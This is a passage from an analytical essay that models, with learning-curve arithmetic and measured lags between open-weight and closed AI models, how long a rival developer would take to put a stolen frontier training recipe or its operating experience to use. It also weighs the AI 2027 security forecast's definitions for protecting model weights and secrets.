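| Experience kept each month | Leader's stock, in months of output | Months to reach half, starting with nothing | Months to reach half, starting with a stolen quarter |
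|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 20 | 13.5 | 7.9 |
| 97% | 33 | 22.8 | 13.3 |

As in the shipyard calculation, fast forgetting helps a rival that started late because it leaves the leader with less experience to match. The rival doesn't learn any faster, and after 2.4 months its stock of experience is worth 2.0 months of output at 75% monthly retention and 2.3 months at 95%. The leader's stock is worth only 4 months of output at 75% retention, compared with 20 at 95%. This also makes the leader less skilled, so for the same output it pays about 1.7 times as much per unit at 75% retention as it would at 95%.

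The effect reverses if a frontier run requires a fixed level of skill, regardless of the leader's level. Suppose a company needs a stock worth three months of output before it can finish such a run. It would reach that stock in 3.2 months at 95% retention and 4.8 months at 75%. If the run required five months' worth, a company with 75% retention would never reach it at that rate of training.

If nothing is forgotten, which Thompson thought possible for the shipyards, a leader with steady output increases its stock of experience indefinitely. A newcomer that starts five years later then needs five years to reach half the leader's stock. The table therefore covers only part of the range that the shipyard evidence allows.

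### What the stolen files are worth

The formula so far gives the rival no benefit from the theft, although stolen files can include incident logs, alarm thresholds and recovery programs. If those are worth a share h of the leader's stock, the rival's position after t months is

rival's share = 1 − (1 − h) × r^t

With h = 1/4, the time to reach half falls to about 1.4 months at 75% retention and 7.9 months at 95%. This assumes the stolen experience fades at the same rate as the rest, which seems reasonable because the leader's machines and software keep changing after the theft.

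At 95% retention, the theft saves the rival 5.6 months, the time it would have needed to gain that quarter through its own training. At 75% retention, it saves one month. A developer therefore has more to lose from the theft of its records the longer its experience stays useful.

The figure of a quarter is invented, and it is probably too high for a thief whose chips and software differ from the owner's. If the files were equivalent to only 5% of the leader's stock, a rival at 95% retention would still need 12.5 months, one month less than without the files.

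### Rivals that train less

Few rivals could match a leader's output. If a rival trains at a fifth of the leader's rate, the formula for a newcomer becomes

rival's share = 1/5 × (1 − r^t)

The rival's stock of experience never exceeds a fifth of the leader's, and its unit cost settles at about 1.7 times the leader's. Stealing a quarter of the leader's stock helps only temporarily, because the rival can't sustain that level. Its unit cost starts 56% above the leader's and rises to 68% above as the stolen experience fades.

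Even a fifth may be too optimistic for Chinese developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If developers in both countries used their chips the same way, Chinese developers would train at about a seventh of the American rate, and their unit costs would settle at 1.9 times the American level. The gap between individual companies can be larger. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Both comparisons cover more than large training jobs, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.

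### A leader that keeps growing

The assumption that the leader's output is steady fits frontier AI poorly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year, so recent training outweighs all earlier training. Fivefold annual growth is a continuous rate of ln(5), or 1.61 a year, and the leader's cumulative output equals its current annual output divided by 1.61. Even if the leader has forgotten nothing, its accumulated experience equals only about 7.5 months of training at its current rate.

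Growth therefore shortens a rival's catch-up in the same way as forgetting. If output grows by a factor of G each month and the rival matches it, the rival's share is 1 − (r ÷ G)^t.

| Growth in output | Leader's stock without forgetting, in months of current output | Months to reach half without forgetting | Months to reach half at 95% retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | as long as it has been training | as long as the leader's head start | 13.5 |
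| 2.5-fold a year | 13 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| fivefold a year | 7.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The 2.5-fold row uses Bogaart and colleagues' figure for how much the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown since 2024. That figure covers chips for all purposes, whereas the fivefold figure is for training frontier models. With either figure, the uncertainty about forgetting matters much less than it did for a leader with steady output. But the rival has to keep up with the growth. To stay on the fivefold row for a year, it would have to train with five times as much computing power at the end of the year as at the start.

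A smaller rival's delay depends on whether it is trying to catch up with the leader or only to run the stolen recipe. Suppose its output is a fifth of the leader's, both grow fivefold a year, and neither forgets anything. The rival will never have more than a fifth of the leader's current accumulated experience. After about 13 months, though, it will have as much experience as the leader had on the day of the theft. That may be enough to run the stolen recipe, but by then the leader will be training with about six times as much computing power as on that day.

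### What lost hours mean in days

Estimating the delay requires converting the higher unit cost into time. A run that takes 90 days at 85% goodput contains 76.5 days of useful work (90 × 0.85). At 50% goodput, the rival needs 153 days to do the same work and finishes about two months later.

But on an 80% curve, inexperience alone would rarely reduce goodput that far. The leader in this example loses 15% of its time. A rival with half the leader's experience would lose a quarter more, or about 19%, and finish in 94 days. With a fifth of the leader's experience, it would lose 25% of its time and need 102 days. Goodput would fall to 50% only if the rival had about 2% of the leader's experience. A newcomer that matched the leader's output would pass that 2% within about two weeks, even at 95% retention.

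A rival would therefore lose time by practising for months before launching its main run. If it stole a quarter of the leader's stock, it could start at once and finish in about 100 days. Waiting 7.9 months to build that up to half would shorten the run by only six days. The 2.4 and 13.5 months calculated earlier are how long the rival would remain noticeably less efficient, but it could still produce models during that time.

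These small delays depend heavily on the 80% curve, which doesn't fit every part of the AI record. Meta needed about a year to cut failures on Prometheus by 99%. On an 80% curve, that would require more than 20 doublings of experience, or over a millionfold increase. Evidently, either learning on new hardware can be much steeper, or much of the improvement came from firmware and the removal of weak parts.

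| Progress ratio | Lost time with a fifth of the leader's stock | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 95 days |
| 80% | 25% | 102 days |
| 70% | 34% | 117 days |
| 60% | 49% | 150 days |

A steeper learning curve means a larger penalty for missing experience. On a 60% curve, one of the values that would fit Meta's figures, a rival with a fifth of the stock of experience loses nearly half its time.

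### Runs that finish with a damaged model

A run can have high goodput and still produce a worthless model, most obviously because of silent data corruption. Meta detected six cases in 54 days of training Llama 3, and at that rate a 90-day run would have ten. Suppose, as a worst case, that any missed fault ruins the model and that the team finds out only at the end.

A team with a 1% chance of missing each fault completes the run with a probability of 0.99^10, or 90%. It needs 1.1 attempts on average, which take 100 days. A team with a 10% chance succeeds 35% of the time and needs an average of 2.9 attempts, which take 258 days. The less careful team takes over five months longer, although both could report the same goodput.

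The real difference would usually be smaller, because most corruption does little harm and a team that notices the damage after two weeks has to repeat only those two weeks. But the example suggests that misjudging whether a run is healthy could delay a newcomer far more than slow restarts would, and that a program for detecting corruption might be more useful to a thief than one for restarting failed jobs.

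If the finished model is disappointing, a thief also has to work out whether the cause is his hardware, a mistake in his copy, or some detail that the recipe's owner never wrote down. The owner can compare the result with its own earlier runs, but the thief may have to repeat parts of the training to find the cause.

### What counts as experience?

The calculation assumes that a developer learns equally from every unit of output, so for AI training the result can depend on which unit is chosen. Suppose the leader has completed four large runs, each using five times as many chip-hours as the one before, and the rival has completed one run as large as the leader's latest. If experience is measured in runs, the rival has a quarter of the leader's experience and pays 56% more per unit. Measuring it in chip-hours raises the rival's share to 80% and lowers the extra cost per unit to 7%.

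Neither count is clearly right, because a bigger cluster gives engineers more practice with broken chips but not with faults that appear only late in a run. According to Epoch AI, developers spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. A thousand small experiments may use as many chip-hours as one long run on the whole cluster, but they would teach engineers much less about keeping the cluster's chips synchronized.

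There have also been too few large runs to estimate the parameters. Economists still disagree about forgetting in the shipyards, which produced thousands of ships, while a leading AI developer may have completed only a handful of frontier runs. xAI released Grok 3 between five and seven months after it first trained on Colossus. At 75% monthly retention, a newcomer that matched the leader's output for six months would have 82% of the leader's stock of experience and a 7% higher unit cost. At 95% retention, it would have 26% of the stock and a 53% higher unit cost. Outsiders can't tell which retention rate is closer to xAI's without its failure records, and the calculation assumes a newcomer with no experience, whereas xAI's staff already had some.

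A change of hardware breaks the assumption that the leader's stock of experience is steady. Suppose the leader moves to a new chip and only half of its experience carries over, while a newcomer starts on the same chip in the same month. At 95% retention, the newcomer would reach half the leader's stock in 7.9 months instead of 13.5. Stealing a quarter of the leader's old stock would have shortened the delay by the same amount.

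None of these formulas accounts for the leader's recipe continuing to improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, and a stolen recipe takes 13.5 months to get working, newer methods will by then need less than a third as much. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a stolen idea can lose its value either because better methods replace it or because other developers discover it for themselves. Some ideas give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may do so for years. A three-month delay could therefore make one part of a recipe useless and hardly affect the rest.

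Automation could raise both monthly retention and the share of the leader's stock that a thief can steal. If agents preserve procedures that engineers would have forgotten, retention might rise from 95% to 97%, and a newcomer with no stolen files would need 22.8 months to reach half the leader's stock, longer than before. But those procedures would also exist as files. If that raised the share a thief could steal from a quarter to 40%, the thief would need only 6.0 months, down from 7.9.

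Agents could also make either company learn faster. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought leading developers were perhaps gaining a noticeable but not yet decisive advantage from using their best models in their own research, and it expected that to change within a few years. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. An estimate that assumes a constant speed of learning could therefore be out of date before the rival finishes its first training run.

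### The AI 2027 security forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate most AI research during 2027. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of its supplements, estimates how well American and Chinese developers will protect their models and methods. It uses separate five-level scales for the security of weights and algorithmic secrets, with levels based on the strength of attacker a company can resist.

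For secrets, Dean considers the ten most useful kilobytes of information a company has produced in the past month. The company meets a given level if it has a 95% chance of keeping an attacker of that strength from taking more than one of those kilobytes. A kilobyte is about a thousand characters, or one paragraph. Stealing the weights would mean moving about two terabytes. Dean describes the difference as a factor of around a million, but those figures give a factor of about two billion.

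The measure suits compact ideas, which employees can remember. Dean assumes that around a thousand people at a leading American company have fairly broad access to such ideas, and that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might buy some of them. The measure is much less suited to operating experience. A training pipeline of 20,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, would fill 800 kilobytes, so a leak of one kilobyte a month would take 67 years to reveal it all. The definition also leaves out the time a thief needs to put the information to use.

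In the scenario, American companies remain poorly protected against the theft of secrets through 2026, yet China stays about six months behind until it steals the leading American model's weights in early 2027. Leaked ideas alone don't close the gap, as one would expect if a thief also needed experience, but a shortage of chips could also explain the lag. The lag is an assumption about models inside the companies, so it can't confirm an estimate of the delay from inexperience.

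Running the stolen weights gives the thief's engineers no practice in training models. But if the stolen model can do AI research, it could help them plan and monitor their next training run. The delay formulas have no term for this help either.

### Measured lags between developers

Researchers have measured how far the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded an open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

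By this method, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, because it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Several earlier releases started between two and six months behind, including Llama 3.1 at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

The estimate also depends on the ability tested. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They advise caution because some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June,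 lagged by four months on narrow tasks and seven months on extended attacks on simulated networks.

In early 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in general abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter lags may understate how far behind open-weight models are. A closed developer may also have had its model for months before releasing it, which would make the true lag longer.

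### Why the lags don't isolate experience

A rival that matches a leading model three months after its release may have started work before that release, so the lag doesn't show how long copying takes. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a competitor's new methods on the day of release would still have to complete a training run, which might take three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared only 64 days after the model it matched, so its developer, Moonshot, must have started the work earlier or improved a model it already had. The two development programmes overlapped, and the 64 days don't measure how long either took.

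The lags also combine opposing effects, because a shortage of chips slows a developer down while distillation speeds it up. Epoch AI's rough guess is that training on a stronger model's output can reduce the computing power a developer needs by several times. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text. That reduction is an upper limit on the benefit of distillation, because Olmo 3's developers also used other techniques. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion word fragments from Claude, about 25 times as many as it takes to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model.

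Knowledge also spreads without theft or distillation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, from limited public information within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's first. This spread of knowledge could keep the lag short even if operating experience is hard to acquire.

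The total lag isn't enough to work out how much each factor contributed. Suppose a shortage of chips sets a rival back eight months, missing experience adds one, and distillation and published research save six. The lag is three months. It would also be three months if the shortage added six months, missing experience added four, and distillation and published research saved seven. Missing experience adds four times as much delay in the second case, but the finished models would have the same scores.

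Amazon's Ergo shows that experience with large clusters is a poor predictor of the lag. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, has trained its own Nova models, and can buy chips that Moonshot can't legally import. Yet Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon released its weights on 1 December, nearly three times Kimi's lag at release. Amazon may have cared more about cost than about the highest score, or it may have had a weaker recipe.

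The lags are an even weaker guide to how long a newcomer would take. Moonshot and Z.ai, the developer of GLM, had trained many models before the ones in these comparisons. Their short lags are evidence that missing experience doesn't keep established Chinese developers a year behind on these tests, at least with help from distillation and publications. A company attempting its first large run with a stolen recipe could still take much longer.
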